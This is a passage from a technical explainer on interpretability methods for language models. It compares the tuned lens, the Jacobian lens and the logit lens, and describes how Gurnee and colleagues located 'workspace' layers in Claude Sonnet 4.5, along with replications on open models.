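Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens predicted Sonnet 4.5's output, the task it was trained on, better than the logit or Jacobian lens at every depth. Through most of the network, the Jacobian lens had a higher KL divergence than even the uncorrected logit lens.

The tuned lens is the better choice for measuring how early the final answer becomes predictable. One such measure is prediction depth, the number of layers after which the top word stops changing. Belrose and colleagues found that questions with a greater prediction depth tended to be those whose answers Pythia 12B had settled on later in training. This relationship was stronger with the tuned lens than with the logit lens on 8 of 11 tasks.

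Accurate forecasts are a drawback for a researcher who wants to know whether the model passes through "Mars" on the way to "red". Gurnee and colleagues say that in their experience the tuned lens added no useful signal beyond the other two. Pettyjohn and colleagues, who train lenses themselves, accept that such lenses can skip intermediate steps and consider the two approaches complementary.

### Shortcuts between layers and the future lens

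Other trained readouts fit different targets. At about the same time as the tuned lens, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, fitted a matrix A that predicts the activation at a later layer from the activation at an earlier one. They chose the matrix that minimised the squared error

Σ ‖A h_ℓ − h_ℓ′‖²

over 9,000 sentences from Wikipedia. This is ordinary linear regression and works for any pair of layers. If the later layer is the last one, W_U can turn the result into words. The tuned lens only has to get the output probabilities right, whereas this method tries to reproduce every entry of the activation, including any that hardly affect the output.

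Up to layer 44 of the 48-layer GPT-2, the top word from this shortcut matched the model's output over 20 percentage points more often than the top word from the unchanged activation. The researchers also read the top five words at each layer of BERT for 50 sentences. The words fitted the sentence 85.4% of the time with the shortcut and 52.8% without it. One sentence ended with "had shoulder surgery in" followed by a hidden word. At layer 12, the unchanged activation gave words such as "cyclist" and "emergencies", while the shortcut gave years such as "2009". BERT's final choice was "september".

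The shortcuts can also save computation by letting a model stop early when a middle layer gives a good prediction. With a target of 95% accuracy, they let GPT-2 skip an additional 7.9% of its layers. *Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions* (2024) made the shortcuts much smaller by replacing the full matrix with two thin ones that pass the activation through a bottleneck 1% as wide as the residual stream.

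Yom Din and colleagues concluded from fitted linear maps that GPT-2 and BERT often predict their final output in early layers. But as with the tuned lens, a good fit shows only that the map can predict the output from an early activation, which is possible even if the model has not yet made that prediction.

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) asked whether a single activation in GPT-J-6B contains information about tokens beyond the next one. For example, after "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model predicts "New" and then "York". They tried to recover "York" from the activation at "in", before the model had produced "New".

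Future Lens first trained linear maps from a single activation to predict either the last layer's activation at a later position or the later token directly. It then moved the activation into an unrelated prompt, such as a request to say more about something, and let the model continue. The best method replaced that prompt with ten learned vectors, optimised so that the continuation matched the original one.

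The learned prompt predicted the token after next most accurately at middle layers, with more than 48% accuracy at the best layer, while predictions of the immediate next token were most accurate at the last layer. At layer 14, when the activation came from a token of four or more characters, the learned prompt was right 52.1% of the time, compared with 24.4% for the linear map to the later activation.

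That comparison is uneven because the learned prompt uses all the model's remaining layers, and the model also receives "New" before it has to produce "York". Guessing the most common word after the previous one scored 20.1%. The activation clearly contributes something beyond this, but the remaining layers may do much of the computation that turns it into "York".

### Trained lenses in 2025 and 2026

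Recent work has focused on making trained lenses smaller. The number of entries in a translator's matrix is the square of the residual stream's width, so a full set of translators for a large model can be about as large as the model itself. Pettyjohn and colleagues describe two attempts to reduce this size: LoRA Lens (2025), which reads individual attention heads in models of up to 8 billion parameters, and a 2026 method by Trimigno, Lombardo and Cagnoni, which reads the residual stream in models of up to 32 billion.

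Their own system, OmniLens, writes the matrix as

A_ℓ = I + (α/r) B_ℓ C_ℓ

where I is the identity, α is a fixed scale, and B_ℓ and C_ℓ are thin matrices that pass the activation through only r dimensions. With a stream of 4,096 numbers and r = 64, six of these translators together need about 19% as many parameters as one ordinary translator. On GPT-2 Small, this raised the average KL divergence from 0.543 to 0.600. OmniLens can also save memory during training by comparing only the most probable tokens.

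These savings allowed the researchers to train 482 lenses on LLaMA-3.3-70B, covering attention and MLPs as well as the residual stream. They found that the components where a behaviour is easiest to see are not always the ones where an edit changes it most. Their lenses are still trained to match the model's final output, so they can still predict an answer before the model has computed it.

The choice of lens matters more for some questions than for others. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which studies when open models can explain closed ones, replaced the logit lens with tuned lenses on 100 prompts and found no sign that this affected its results, though it trained each lens only once. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) trained its lenses to predict the true probabilities of sequences generated by known random processes. It acknowledges that such a lens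 may reveal mechanisms that the model doesn't use. That risk was acceptable because the study tested whether the activations contain useful structure.

Skipping ahead is a bigger concern for *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), which uses the tuned lens to look for the unstated intermediate answer in two-hop questions. The paper checks the intermediate answer's rank at every layer, so it could find a word like "Mars" even when other words rank higher. But if the word is missing, the model may not have used it, or the lens may have replaced it with the final answer.

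## How does the Jacobian lens work, and does it read better?

Like the tuned lens, the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, applies a separate matrix at each layer before the final normalisation and W_U. But Gurnee and colleagues compute its matrices without training, by measuring how the final residual stream responds to small changes in an activation and averaging the result over many texts.

### What a Jacobian measures

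The derivative of a function with one input and one output is its slope, the rate at which the output changes when the input changes slightly. A Jacobian is a table of such slopes for a function with several inputs and outputs. Take the function that turns (x, y) into (xy, x + y). At the point (1, 2), its Jacobian is:

| | Slope for x | Slope for y |
|---|---|---|
| First output, xy | 2 | 1 |
| Second output, x + y | 1 | 1 |

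Multiplying this table by a small change in the inputs predicts the change in the outputs. If x and y both rise by 0.1, the predicted change is (0.3, 0.2) and the true change is (0.31, 0.2). The prediction can be far off for large changes. If both inputs rise by 10, the predicted change in the first output is 30, but the true change is 130. The slopes also depend on the starting point. At (5, 2), the slope of xy with respect to y is 5 instead of 1.

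In a transformer, the input is the activation h_(ℓ,t) at layer ℓ and position t, and the output is the final residual stream h_(final,t′) at position t′. All the layers in between make up the function. Adding a small vector δ to the activation changes the output by about

Δh_(final,t′) ≈ (∂h_(final,t′) / ∂h_(ℓ,t)) δ

The part in brackets is the Jacobian, a square matrix with one row and one column for each number in the residual stream. Attention carries information only forwards, so δ can affect only position t and later positions.

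Every prompt and every pair of positions gives a different Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues average them into one matrix per layer:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_(final,t′) / ∂h_(ℓ,t)]

E stands for the average over prompts, over positions t, and over all positions t′ from t onwards. A sequence of 128 tokens contains 8,256 such pairs. The lens applies this matrix to the activation before the usual final steps:

J-lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

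### The three-word model again

In the three-word model, the middle layer's activation was h = (1, 2), which the logit lens read as "dog", while the model's output was "cat". Suppose the averaged Jacobian J is the matrix that swaps the two coordinates. Then J h = (2, 1), and the logits are 2 for "cat", 1.5 for "the" and 1 for "dog", so the Jacobian lens reads "cat". If J is the identity instead, J h is still (1, 2), and the Jacobian lens reads "dog", as the logit lens did.

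The Jacobian J shows whether the later layers added the fixed vector (1, −1) or exchanged the two entries, which the logit lens couldn't show. Adding the same vector to every activation doesn't change any slope, so in that case J is the identity and the Jacobian lens reads "dog", the word the middle layer held. If the later layers exchanged the entries, the middle layer already held "cat" in other coordinates, and the lens reads "cat".

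The J-lens therefore corrects for changes of coordinates but has no constant vector like the tuned lens's b_ℓ. It leaves out anything the later layers add equally to every activation, which may be one reason its probabilities match the model's output poorly.

The readout also applies the slopes beyond the small changes they describe, because it multiplies them by the whole activation, as if the remaining layers were linear. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tested how well the slopes predict larger changes in 19 language models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. It added the lens vector of one word about halfway through each model and measured the shift in the log-probabilities of other words. In 18 of the 19 models, the edit brought the chosen word to the top of a list of 1,500 candidates for at least 92% of the words tested. The predicted and measured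 shifts in the other words had an average rank correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.01 to 0.04 after shuffling the words. The slopes therefore roughly predict the order of the effects, even when the edit is strong enough to change the top word.

### Why the average matters

A Jacobian computed from a single prompt reflects both the model's general disposition to say a word and how the model uses the concept in that prompt. Gurnee and colleagues average Jacobians over many contexts to preserve the general disposition and dilute the prompt-specific use.

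Ten hypothetical prompts each use "spider" differently. On a question about legs, a little more "spider" in the activation raises the score of "8" by 0.9. On a question about webs, it raises "silk" by 0.9, and so on. On all ten prompts, it also raises the score of "spider" by 0.3. A lens built from the first prompt alone would translate the spider direction as "8". Averaged over all ten prompts, the effect on "8" falls to 0.09 while the effect on "spider" stays at 0.3, so a lens built from the average translates the direction as "spider".

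Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives another reason in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*. A regression from middle to final activations picks up whatever tends to accompany a concept by the end of the network, including things that later layers compute from it. The Jacobian measures the effect of a change too small to set off any new processing. This argument from first principles doesn't cover every case. If the model is already looking up the number of legs when it processes a prompt, the result can also respond to small changes, and only the averaging keeps "8" out of the reading.

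Gurnee and colleagues credit Hernandez and colleagues with earlier work that used Jacobians to build a separate linear map between representations for each relation. The map for "plays instrument", for example, takes Miles Davis to "trumpet". The J-lens applies the same approximation to everything the model might output.

### Computing the matrices

A backward pass is the calculation that networks normally use in training to find out how each weight affects the error. It can also give the slopes of any single output number with respect to every activation in the network. The algorithm uses it as follows:

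1. Run the model on a sequence of text and store the activations.
2. Pick one entry of the final residual-stream vector and add up its values at all positions.
3. Run one backward pass from that sum, and average the resulting slopes over the positions of the activations. This gives one row of the matrix for every layer at once.
4. Repeat for each remaining entry, then average the matrices over all sequences.

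Step 2 sums the effects on later positions, whereas the definition of J_ℓ averages them. If all sequences have the same length and every pair of positions counts equally, summing only multiplies the matrix by a constant, which the final normalisation removes.

Gurnee and colleagues use 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens from text that resembles the model's training data. Each sequence requires one backward pass for every dimension of the residual stream. Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, has 3,584 dimensions, so the full procedure would take almost 3.6 million passes, though many can run in parallel.

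Gurnee and colleagues varied the number of sequences used to compute the J-lens from 1 to 1,000. With only 10, it already beat both the logit lens and the tuned lens at finding intermediate concepts, and more text brought modest gains. Nanda considers the results from even a single sequence "pretty respectable".

This makes the method practical for hobbyists. *JLence*, a personal project that rebuilt the J-lens on a Mac using small amounts of text, took about 90 seconds to compute the matrices for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and about 20 minutes for Gemma 2 9B. Nanda and two collaborators used four prompts to compute a lens for a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B (397 billion parameters). That took about an hour on eight high-end GPUs, and the lens seemed to work reasonably well, though they didn't check it closely.

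Once the matrices have been computed, reading each layer takes only one extra matrix multiplication. Researchers can also download precomputed matrices for a number of models from *Jacobian Lens*, a collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

### Variants of the lens

The formula leaves several choices open, starting with which layer to stop at. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues by default measure effects on the residual stream just before the last layer, because including that layer sometimes made the readings noisier. They suspect that the last layer mostly refines the next-token probabilities and adds little meaning.

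Another choice is whether to freeze the attention patterns. Changing an activation alters what an attention head moves to later positions, and it can also alter which positions the head draws on. The frozen variant blocks the second effect by holding the attention weights fixed.

By default, the Jacobian lens combines the effect on the output at the current position with the effects on outputs at all later positions. Researchers can also keep only the current position, which makes the method more like the logit lens, or only the later positions.

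Gurnee and colleagues tested five recipes, using both the mean and the median over prompts for each, and found fairly consistent results. Stopping before the last layer and taking the mean worked slightly better for finding intermediate concepts, and freezing attention could increase the effect of edits.

Nanda draws a stronger conclusion from the same tests. He argues that most of the J-lens's advantage must come from counting effects on later tokens, because variants limited to the current token only mildly outperform the logit lens. His example is the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At the word "Jordan", the model already retrieves "basketball" along with other facts about the player. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word but likely to appear soon after, so a lens that counts effects on later tokens can find it more easily.

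Some choices, such as whether to leave out the first few tokens of each sequence, matter more in small models. Leaving them out made no meaningful difference on Sonnet 4.5, but *J-Lens a Failed Replication on GPT-2* found a large difference on GPT-2. In the early layers, the model's own next token had a typical rank of 8,320 when the lens used all tokens and 408 when it skipped the first 32.

A single average may also be too coarse for some purposes. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes a version that sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each cluster, and combines the eight resulting matrices using positive or negative weights.

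### Three ways to read an activation

The ranked list is the most familiar reading. It shows which words the activation disposes the model to say, on average over contexts.

A researcher interested in one concept doesn't need the whole list. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is the lens vector for one token. Apart from the final normalisation, a token's logit is the inner product of its lens vector with the activation, so a researcher can compute the score for "spider" alone and check whether it exceeds some threshold.

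Because lens vectors overlap, one concept can raise the scores of many related words and fill the top of the list with near-duplicates. Sparse decomposition addresses this by representing the activation as a combination of a few lens vectors. Suppose an activation is (3, 1), and the lens vectors for "spider", "spiders" and "legs" are (1, 0), (0.96, −0.28) and (0, 1), each of length one. Their scores are 3, 2.6 and 1, so "spider" and "spiders" rank highest. But three units of "spider" and one of "legs" reproduce the activation exactly, so the decomposition doesn't need "spiders".

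Gurnee and colleagues find such combinations with gradient pursuit, an algorithm that builds them one vector at a time. It first selects the vector that best matches the activation, here "spider", and subtracts its contribution. This leaves (0, 1), which "legs" matches perfectly and "spiders" doesn't match at all. After each selection, the algorithm readjusts the coefficients of all the vectors chosen so far, and in this application it keeps them nonnegative. It stops after a set number of vectors, k. Because it works greedily, it finds a good combination but not necessarily the best one.

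Both the ranking and the decomposition work on any direction in the residual stream, including directions that don't come from a single activation. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) applies both to directions it extracts from a model. It reports the highest-scoring tokens and also the lowest-scoring ones, which show what each direction makes the model less likely to say.

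### What the J-space is

The J-space is the set of all activations that a sparse decomposition could reproduce exactly, which means every combination of at most k lens vectors with no negative coefficients. Gurnee and colleagues usually set k to 25 or less.

The J-space is a union of cones, one for each choice of k vectors. Despite its name, it isn't a subspace in the mathematical sense, because a subspace contains the sum of any two of its members and every multiple of each, including negative ones. For example, if the only vectors are "spider", pointing east, and "legs", pointing north, then with k = 1 the cones are two rays that start at zero, and the sum of the two vectors lies on neither. With k = 2, the J-space is the whole quarter of the plane between the two rays, which contains the sum but no negative multiples of either vector.

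The limit on k is the main restriction on which activations belong to the J-space. Together, the lens vectors typically span the entire residual stream, so if k were unlimited and negative coefficients were allowed, every activation would belong.

Few real activations lie exactly in the J-space, so Gurnee and colleagues split each activation into two components. The J-space component is the nearest point in the J-space, and the non-J-space component is the remainder. The J-space component typically accounts for little of the variation in activations, at most about 10% at any layer.

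*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the paper, explains how the researchers arrived at 25. They kept adding lens vectors to the decomposition until the next one improved it less than a random direction of the same size would have. In the middle layers, the median number of useful vectors levelled off at about 25.

That number probably overstates how many separate ideas are present. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache note in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) that many of the active words overlap in meaning or describe aspects of the same thing. Later analyses by Gurnee's team found about six coherent ideas in total, usually one or two at any layer.

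The J-space also depends on the vocabulary and on the recipe for the lens. To compare two versions, F and G, Gurnee and colleagues first define d_F(x) as the distance from an activation x to the nearest point in F, and d_G(x) in the same way. The distance between the versions is then

Δ(F, G) = √E[(d_F(x) − d_G(x))²]

where E is the average over activations that the model actually produces. Two versions can be close by this measure even if they have no vectors in common, provided that they approximate the same activations equally well.

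### The benchmark

To compare the three lenses, Gurnee and colleagues put together six sets of prompts, covering multi-hop questions, associations, multilingual tasks, poetry, typos and the order of operations in arithmetic. Each prompt requires an intermediate concept known in advance. It is a single token that appears neither in the prompt nor as the predicted next token. For each prompt, the researchers read the activations at one chosen position.

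Pass@k is the share of concepts for which the right word is among the lens's top k tokens in at least one layer. If "Mars" ranks third at best, it counts towards pass@3 and pass@10 but not pass@1. The researchers computed pass@k for a range of k values and summarised the curve in one number, which would be 1 for a lens that always ranked the concept first.

The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-hop questions and associations, and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last overall and recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry. In those two sets, the next token at the chosen position is a full stop or a line break, so a lens that predicts the next token is unlikely to show the concept.

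The J-lens's modest lead on multi-hop questions is notable because these questions resemble the spider prompt. However, the scoring may hide some of the J-lens's advantage because it counts a concept as recovered whichever layer it appears in. Nanda suggests that many intermediate concepts are still present in late layers, where the logit lens works well. The scores therefore understate how useful the J-lens would be for finding the layer where a concept first appears.

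Individual prompts show this difference. On the "Mars" prompt, the J-lens already gave "color" below L58, while the logit lens returned fragments such as "vah" and "valea" there. On a mental arithmetic prompt, both lenses showed "nine" and then "seven", but only the J-lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" at earlier layers. The gap was widest on the protein sequence and the face drawn in text characters, where the logit lens gave mostly noise. In the earliest layers, both lenses were noisy on all the prompts.

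The benchmark measures whether a lens shows a concept that the researchers were already looking for, but not how often it shows concepts that the model isn't using. Nanda expects the J-lens to produce some false positives and would like data on how many. Gurnee and colleagues partly address this by editing activations along each lens's vectors, and the J-lens vectors had the largest effects there too. The benchmark also leaves out concepts that need more than one token, for which the ordinary J-lens has no vector.

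### Why it is poor at predicting the next token

Gurnee and colleagues see the J-lens's poor next-token predictions as a strength, because a lens that shows "Mars" when the model is about to output "red" will necessarily predict the output badly.

This affects how to interpret *J-Lens a Failed Replication on GPT-2*, in which a self-described beginner compared the J-lens with the logit lens on two small versions of GPT-2. The main test was how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers of the smaller model and did better at only 1 of 23 layers of the larger one, by a margin the author dismisses as a rounding error.

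Since the J-lens is also the worst of the three at this task in Sonnet 4.5, the result doesn't contradict the original paper.

The post's other test, which is stronger evidence, checked how well each lens predicted the tokens one to five places further on. The J-lens should have an advantage here because it counts effects on later tokens, but it still did worse at every distance, and in the larger model the gap was wider at five places than at one. The post computed the lenses from only 30 sequences, though using 150 barely changed the main result. It also used GPT-2, on which the logit lens works unusually well, and did not test for unstated intermediate concepts.

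In one of its checks, the author set all but the largest 1% of the matrix's entries to zero, and the J-lens still appeared to win at 7 of the 11 layers. But across 60 prompts it produced only nine different top words, all generic filler. Common tokens such as commas are often the right answer, so a lens can rank well on next-token prediction without reading anything from the activation. Gurnee and colleagues' benchmark is less prone to this problem because it tests for specific concepts.

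### Replications on open models

The spider example also works on a much smaller model than Sonnet 4.5. *J-Space* ran both lenses on Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layers 22 to 24, after which words such as "legs" and "claws" ranked higher. With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, followed by "eight" at layer 29.

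*JLence* tested each lens on a question about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and recorded how highly the lens ranked "Paris". The table lists actual layer numbers, and ranks start at zero.

| Model | "Paris" with the J-lens | "Paris" with the logit lens in the middle layers | Logit lens noisy until about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | rank 2–4 at layers 7–13 | rank 173–7,962 | layer 22 |
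| Qwen2.5 7B | rank 11–61 at layers 8–10 | rank 50,000–120,000 | layer 22 |
| Gemma 2 2B | rank 89 at layers 7–8 | rank 5,000–192,000 | layer 18 |
| Gemma 2 9B | rank 0 by layer 25 | rank 4,000–150,000 | layer 31 |

The J-lens finds "Paris" earlier in all four models, but "Paris" is the final answer, and finding the answer early is what makes the tuned lens suspect. The readings for "France", the unstated intermediate step, are therefore more informative. In the smallest model, "France" ranked first at layer 6, just before "Paris" rose to the top few. In Gemma 2 9B, "France" stayed close behind "Paris" from layer 25 to layer 40. These results all come from a single prompt.

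*JLence* also found that the J-lens sometimes predicts the next token better than the logit lens does. At layer 19 of Qwen2.5 7B, the J-lens's top word matched the model's output 10.7% of the time, compared with 2.7% for the logit lens. But in the 1.5B model, the logit lens did as well or better in the middle layers.

The broadest replication so far is in Nanda's contribution to the *External commentary*. Anthropic gave Nanda an advance draft of the paper, and he, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia tested the J-lens on Qwen 3.6 27B, using 25 prompts and new versions of the six benchmark sets. The multilingual and typo results replicated. Association scores were low, but the team counted this as a success because their data allowed only one correct word and related words ranked much higher than others. Multi-hop results were weak, possibly because the questions were too easy for the model. The poetry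 and arithmetic results did not replicate, which the team attributes to possible mistakes of their own or to Qwen being a weaker model.

They also found readings that might not have appeared with an English vocabulary. Qwen's vocabulary includes many Chinese tokens, some of which express a whole phrase. On ambiguous text, such as a line that could be prose or the start of a poem, the J-lens often showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" or "this sentence", and shortly afterwards "song" or "poem". When the researchers added text that made the genre clear, the first two readings became much less common and the genre appeared earlier.

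## Which layers are the workspace layers?

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the workspace layers run from about 38% to about 92% of the way through the model. Gurnee and colleagues divide the layers into three regions. In the early layers, the Jacobian lens gives mostly noise. In the workspace layers, it tends to give words for what the text is about or what the model is working out. In the last few layers, it gives the next token.

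In one experiment, the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They read the activation at "ook", in the middle of "crookedly". At intermediate layers, the top words included "fruit", "thinking" and "imagery", and "orange" ranked first across a range of layers. In the final layers, the top result was "edly", the rest of the word.

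The name "workspace" comes from global workspace theory, which Dehaene and colleagues trace to a 1988 book by Bernard Baars. In this theory, the brain has many specialised processes that work separately, and a small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace where all of them can use it.

The boundaries are approximate. Gurnee and colleagues measured 25 evenly spaced layers and numbered them on a scale from 0 to 100, so neighbouring measurements are about four points apart. The workspace band contains 14 of the 25.

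### Measuring the two boundaries

Five measurements change at or near the same depths:

| Measurement | First third of the layers | About L38 to L92 | Last few layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of lens-vector geometry between layers | One block of similar layers | One long block | One small block |
| Next-token accuracy | Near zero | Rises slowly | Rises steeply |
| Excess kurtosis | Near zero | High | Falls |
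| Persistence across positions | Near chance | High | Falls towards chance |
| Effective dimension | Small | Large | Rises a little further |

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similarly two layers arrange the same words. For each layer, the researchers calculated how similar the lens vectors are to one another, then compared these tables of similarities between layers. If "spider" is close to "ant" and far from "Tuesday" at both L50 and L70, that raises the CKA between them, even if all the vectors have rotated in between.

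CKA shows where the arrangement changes, but not what each block of layers does. Gurnee and colleagues concluded that the middle block was the likely workspace by ruling out the two ends of the network. The last layer's lens vectors must encode the next token, and the first layer's can't mean much because the activation there holds little beyond the current token.

Next-token accuracy is the share of positions where one of the lens's top words matches the model's top prediction. Its steep rise is the main evidence for the late boundary.

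Excess kurtosis measures how far a few extreme scores stand out from the rest. If one of 1,000 words scores 1 and the rest score 0, it is about 995. It is zero for a bell curve, which is roughly what random scores would produce. A value near zero in the early layers therefore suggests that the lens isn't picking out any particular words.

The researchers measured persistence by checking how often the lens's top word at one position was still the top word a few positions later, and comparing that rate with the rate when the positions were shuffled. The next token usually changes at every position, but a topic can last for many tokens, so high persistence in the middle layers suggests that they carry something more abstract than the next token.

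The effective dimension is the fraction of the residual stream's dimensions needed to capture a given share of the variation among lens vectors. In the early layers, the vectors for the whole vocabulary lie close to a small subspace, so the lens can't distinguish words well. They spread over most of the stream at about L38, and a little further in the last layers, where the lens's matrix approaches the identity.

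These five measurements depend on the same lens matrices, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If the matrices described the early layers badly, all five could change at the same depth without a change in the model.

### Mixing two countries

Gurnee and colleagues therefore ran a test whose main measurement doesn't use the lens. They took ordinary sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the blank with a mixture of the embeddings of two country names, A and B:

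e_mix = (1 − α) e_B + α e_A

When α is 0 the model receives country B, and when α is 1 it receives country A. In between, it receives a vector that corresponds to neither name. The researchers used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, increased α from 0 to 1 for each combination, and recorded the activation at the blank at every layer.

They then measured how far each activation had moved along the straight line from its value for B to its value for A. If h(α) is the activation at a given layer, this share can be written as

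s(α) = ⟨h(α) − h(0), h(1) − h(0)⟩ / ‖h(1) − h(0)‖²

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product. The share is always 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. In the early layers, it rises roughly in proportion to α. From about L38, it stays near 0 until α reaches a threshold, then jumps to nearly 1. If the threshold is 0.5, an input that is 40% A gives almost the same result as pure B.

The change takes place over a range of layers. The researchers measured how much α had to increase for the share to rise from 10% to 90%, which would be 0.8 if the share were proportional to α. The required increase fell steeply between about L21 and L42, so the sharpening began well before the workspace band.

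An average share of 0.5 could mean that every activation is halfway between the countries, or that half the activations match A and half match B. The shares for individual sentences, measured at the most ambiguous value of α for each pair, distinguish these cases. Most were near 0.5 in the early layers, but they clustered near 0 and 1 by the middle of the workspace band. For the part of the activation along lens vectors, the split came sooner and was already clear about halfway through the model.

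An unmixed country name began to appear in the lens readouts after only a few layers, but with the most ambiguous mixtures neither name appeared until about L38. The early readouts therefore contain some information, at least at the position of the country name.

This is the best evidence that something changes in the model near L38, because the share doesn't depend on the lens. But the test covers only country names, at the position where they enter the model, and uses mixtures that don't occur in ordinary text. It shows that the activations settle on one country, but it doesn't show that other parts of the model can then use the result. Gurnee and colleagues also cite Janiak and colleagues, who found similarly sharp boundaries in middle layers when they gradually changed one input into another.

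The researchers also used the model's weights alone to measure how unevenly the attention heads in adjacent layers respond to the vectors that MLP neurons add to the stream. High unevenness means that certain heads are specifically tuned to those vectors. The unevenness rose moderately at the start of the workspace band and soon fell back. Like the mixture test, this suggests that the early boundary is not just an artifact of the lens.

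### How much fits in the workspace?

About 25 lens vectors are active in the workspace band, but Gurnee and colleagues found almost none active in the first third of the model. Even within the band, the active vectors never explained more than 10% of the variation in the activations beyond what the same number of random directions explained.

The 10% figure covers only the few lens vectors that are active at a given position and layer, and most of the variation comes from other things. *J-Space* points out that the figure doesn't mean the lens vectors occupy 10% of the model's dimensions or hold 10% of its information.

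To find out what those other things are, Gurnee and colleagues checked whether the directions of individual sparse autoencoder features pointed strongly towards just a few words in the lens. One feature that pointed to a few words had "limit" among its top words, in several languages, and responded to phrases such as "strictly positive", where the model wasn't about to say "limit". The features without such a strong link to a few words included one for the first digit of a page range in a citation and one for the variable in a countdown loop. The share of features that pointed strongly towards a few words began to rise at the start of the band and peaked at about 15%, excluding features that mainly make the model output a particular token.

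To count ideas instead of vectors, the researchers gave the model 80-word lists and read its activations at each comma. A listed word counted as present if it reached the lens's top 25 at any layer in the band. When the words were unrelated, only about six of the words read so far were present at any comma, however long the list had become, and older words had dropped out. At a single layer, L79, only one or two were present, so the band holds more by keeping different words at different layers.

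Lists of related words gave much higher counts. After just "shark", the readout contained "whale", "fish" and "submarine". Within the first few items of a list, nearly all 80 words in the category counted as present, including ones the model hadn't read yet. The top 25 words at each of the band's 14 measured layers provide up to 350 places, enough for the whole category. The model can't be remembering words it hasn't seen, so Gurnee and colleagues conclude that it represents the category through the lens vectors of its members.

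Words disappeared from the readout mainly when the category changed. When a list switched from animals to colours, the first colour filled the readout with colour words and removed most of the animals. In lists with four blocks of 20 related words, a block's words stayed in the readout long after the model had read them, then disappeared within the first few words of the next block.

A calculation and a topic compete for space more than two topics do. The researchers told the model to copy a sentence while thinking about both citrus fruits and farm animals. At tokens where one topic appeared in the lens's top 10, the other also appeared 46% of the time, close to the 53% expected if they appeared independently. When the researchers replaced farm animals with the calculation 3² − 2, the overlap was 9%, compared with an expected 29%. The answer reached the top five somewhere in the copied sentence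 in 72% of trials, down from 95% when the calculation was the only task.

### How the model amplifies and relays lens vectors

If many parts of the model use the concepts the lens finds, the model's weights should respond strongly to lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by feeding lens vectors and random vectors of the same length, one at a time, into the next layer's MLP and comparing the size of the outputs. Before the workspace band, both produced about the same output. Within the band, the output for lens vectors rose to roughly ten times the random level, then fell again in the final layers. The output for the directions that individual neurons write to the stream stayed close to the random level throughout.

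Some amplification is expected, because the lens is built from directions that affect the output. But the researchers compute lens vectors the same way at every layer, so the lens's construction can't explain why amplification appears only within the band. The test also feeds each direction into the MLP alone, whereas real activations contain many other things that can change the MLP's response. The researchers call their measure a first approximation.

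They also compared each neuron's weights with a pool containing equal numbers of lens vectors and weights from neurons in adjacent layers. The closest match was a lens vector for about 15% of neurons before the workspace band and 60% to 65% within it, versus the 50% expected by chance.

Attention heads can carry lens vectors from one position to another, and may strengthen or scramble them. The researchers scored each head on how much it strengthened lens vectors and whether the vector for "spider", for example, still resembled "spider" more than other words afterwards. They call the top 1% of heads in the workspace layers broadcast heads. When they repeated the selection with other sets of directions, such as randomly rotated lens vectors, the best heads scored much lower.

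When the researchers switched off the broadcast heads, 67% of the lens's top 25 words remained at the most affected layers, compared with 86% when they switched off the same number of random heads at the same layers. The model's most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads. In another test, the researchers added a word's lens vector to the activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The model named the word 54% of the time with all heads on and 9% of the time with the broadcast heads off. Switching off random heads did not lower the rate.

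Gurnee and colleagues call this relaying a form of broadcast, a term from global workspace theory. Patrick Butlin and three co-authors, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, question the comparison. In the traditional theory, the workspace sends information to separate modules, but a language model may consist of many overlapping circuits instead. Lens vectors can influence many later computations without playing the workspace's coordinating role. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they have no evidence of clearly separate modules.

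### Differences within the band

Neurons that read from directions aligned with lens vectors are most common in the early workspace layers, while neurons that write to them are most common in the late ones. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that many components read the shared content as soon as it forms, and that writing increases as the model prepares its output. Most broadcast heads are in the first half of the workspace layers.

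From about L38 to L58, the average cosine similarity between the Jacobian lens and logit lens vectors for the same word rises rapidly from near zero to about 0.7. Yet the two lenses' top words rarely match in these layers, and the Jacobian lens most often finds concepts here that the logit lens misses. From about L62, the logit lens starts to show useful intermediate concepts, and its readings move closer to those of the Jacobian lens.

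The steps of a calculation can appear in order through the band. *J-Space* reports that in Claude Opus 4.5, the lens shows 21, then 42, then 49 for (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. Nanda considers this kind of ordering strong evidence because directions computed from average differences between activations, without the lens, work at the same layers. Edits early in the band can also have different effects from edits late in it, which complicates any edit that covers the whole band.

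### How reliable are the boundaries?

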